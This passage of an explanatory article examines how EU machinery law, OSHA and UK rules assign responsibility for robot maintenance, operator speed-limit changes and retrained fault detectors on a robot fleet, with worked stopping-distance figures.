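One complaint about the 2025 maintainability standard is that it doesn't specify who performs the maintenance. This has an advantage, since a wheel that a robot can change may be just as maintainable as one that a technician can change. But a buyer also needs to know which of the two the manufacturer had in mind, because a wheel module could be easy for a person to replace and nearly impossible for a robot's gripper.

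The Machinery Regulation is less neutral. Its safety requirements define an "operator" as a person who runs, maintains or repairs a machine, which excludes the partner robot. Some of its rules still suit robots. Manufacturers must limit the need for human intervention, and they must design parts to make dangerous fitting errors impossible or, failing that, put the necessary information on the parts. A wheel module that fits only one way would help a gripper as much as a technician, but a printed warning would help only if the robot could read it.

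### A comparison with the United States

In the United States, federal workplace law puts more of the burden on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) doesn't certify industrial robots before sale. It has mostly relied on general rules, including employers' duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. The US version of ISO 10218 is voluntary, though it can serve as evidence that a hazard is recognised.

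A robot in an onshore American factory could therefore retrain itself without triggering anything like the EU's new conformity assessment. If the change endangered workers, OSHA would look first at the employer. This is simpler, but nobody outside the company has to examine the learning system beforehand.

OSHA's rule on isolating machines from their energy sources also assumes that people do the servicing. There is little need for it when one robot changes another's wheel in an empty room, but a technician who walks in needs its protection.

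The UK memorandum confirms that the 2026 AI changes don't apply in Great Britain, but the government plans to align its machinery rules with the EU's 2023 regulation and continues to recognise the CE mark.

### Who answers for three changes

For the offshore fleet, responsibility under the Machinery Regulation would probably fall as follows:

| | Like-for-like wheel swap | New speed limit | Retrained fault detector |
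|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Answers for the design of the wheel and the swap | Answers if it planned the change | Answers if it planned the retraining |
| Operator | Must follow the instructions, but doesn't become a manufacturer | Answers if it makes a substantial modification | Answers if it makes a substantial modification |
| Twin supplier | Usually has no separate duty | Answers if it sells the software that sets the limit as a safety component | Answers if it sells the detector as a safety component |
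| Supervisor | Has no personal duty | Has no personal duty | Has no personal duty |

The supervisor's column is empty because the regulation places duties on those who make, import, sell or substantially modify machines. An employee who changes a setting at work normally acts for the employer. A careless supervisor can still be disciplined or held responsible under other laws, and separate rules cover compensation for injuries.

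**The wheel swap** is the easiest case. It is ordinary maintenance because the manufacturer planned it and an identical module creates no new hazard. If the partner fits the wheel badly, the swap is still not a substantial modification, but the robot may be unsafe to use. A module from another supplier needs more care, especially if its lock is weaker.

**The speed limit** depends on who changes it and by how much. The robot may lower its own limit when a motor fails if the manufacturer planned for that. Suppose the operator instead raises the limit above the approved 0.5 metres per second, and the robot's sensor detects people up to 1 metre away. With the same braking as in the earlier docking example, the robot needs:

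| Speed | Stopping distance | Is the sensor's range enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.60 m | Yes |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.84 m | Yes |
| 0.7 m/s | 1.12 m | No |

At 0.7 metres per second, the robot needs a sensor with a longer range. If fitting one means modifying the safety control system, the change is substantial and the operator becomes the manufacturer. At 0.6 metres per second, the risk also increases, but the existing sensor is enough, so the change probably isn't substantial. The operator should still check that the sensor's range is long enough, because a robot with a failed motor needs more room to stop.

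**The retrained detector** is the hardest case. Suppose it protects visiting technicians by stopping the robot when a wheel is about to come off. If the manufacturer designed it to retrain on the robot, it is self-evolving and needs independent assessment. If the manufacturer retrains it on shore and sends out a planned update, the manufacturer is still responsible, but a notified body must be involved only under the broad reading.

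If the operator retrains the detector without the manufacturer's agreement, the new version may miss loose wheels that the old one caught. That increases the risk to technicians, but the change is substantial only if it also requires the kind of added protection described in the fourth condition. The operator could therefore make the robot less safe without legally becoming its manufacturer, though it would still have to keep its workers safe.

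The regulation doesn't clearly assign responsibility when a robot makes a dangerous change that nobody planned. Only a person or company, not a robot, can carry out a substantial modification under the regulation. The manufacturer is most likely to be held responsible, because it had to design the robot so that it couldn't make such changes. The operator is more likely to be held responsible if it switched off a limit or gave the robot data that the instructions prohibited.

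Before buying the robots, the operator should get the manufacturer to list every change the robots may make to themselves, with the tested range for each. Without that list, if somebody is hurt, the two companies could end up arguing over what the manufacturer had foreseen.
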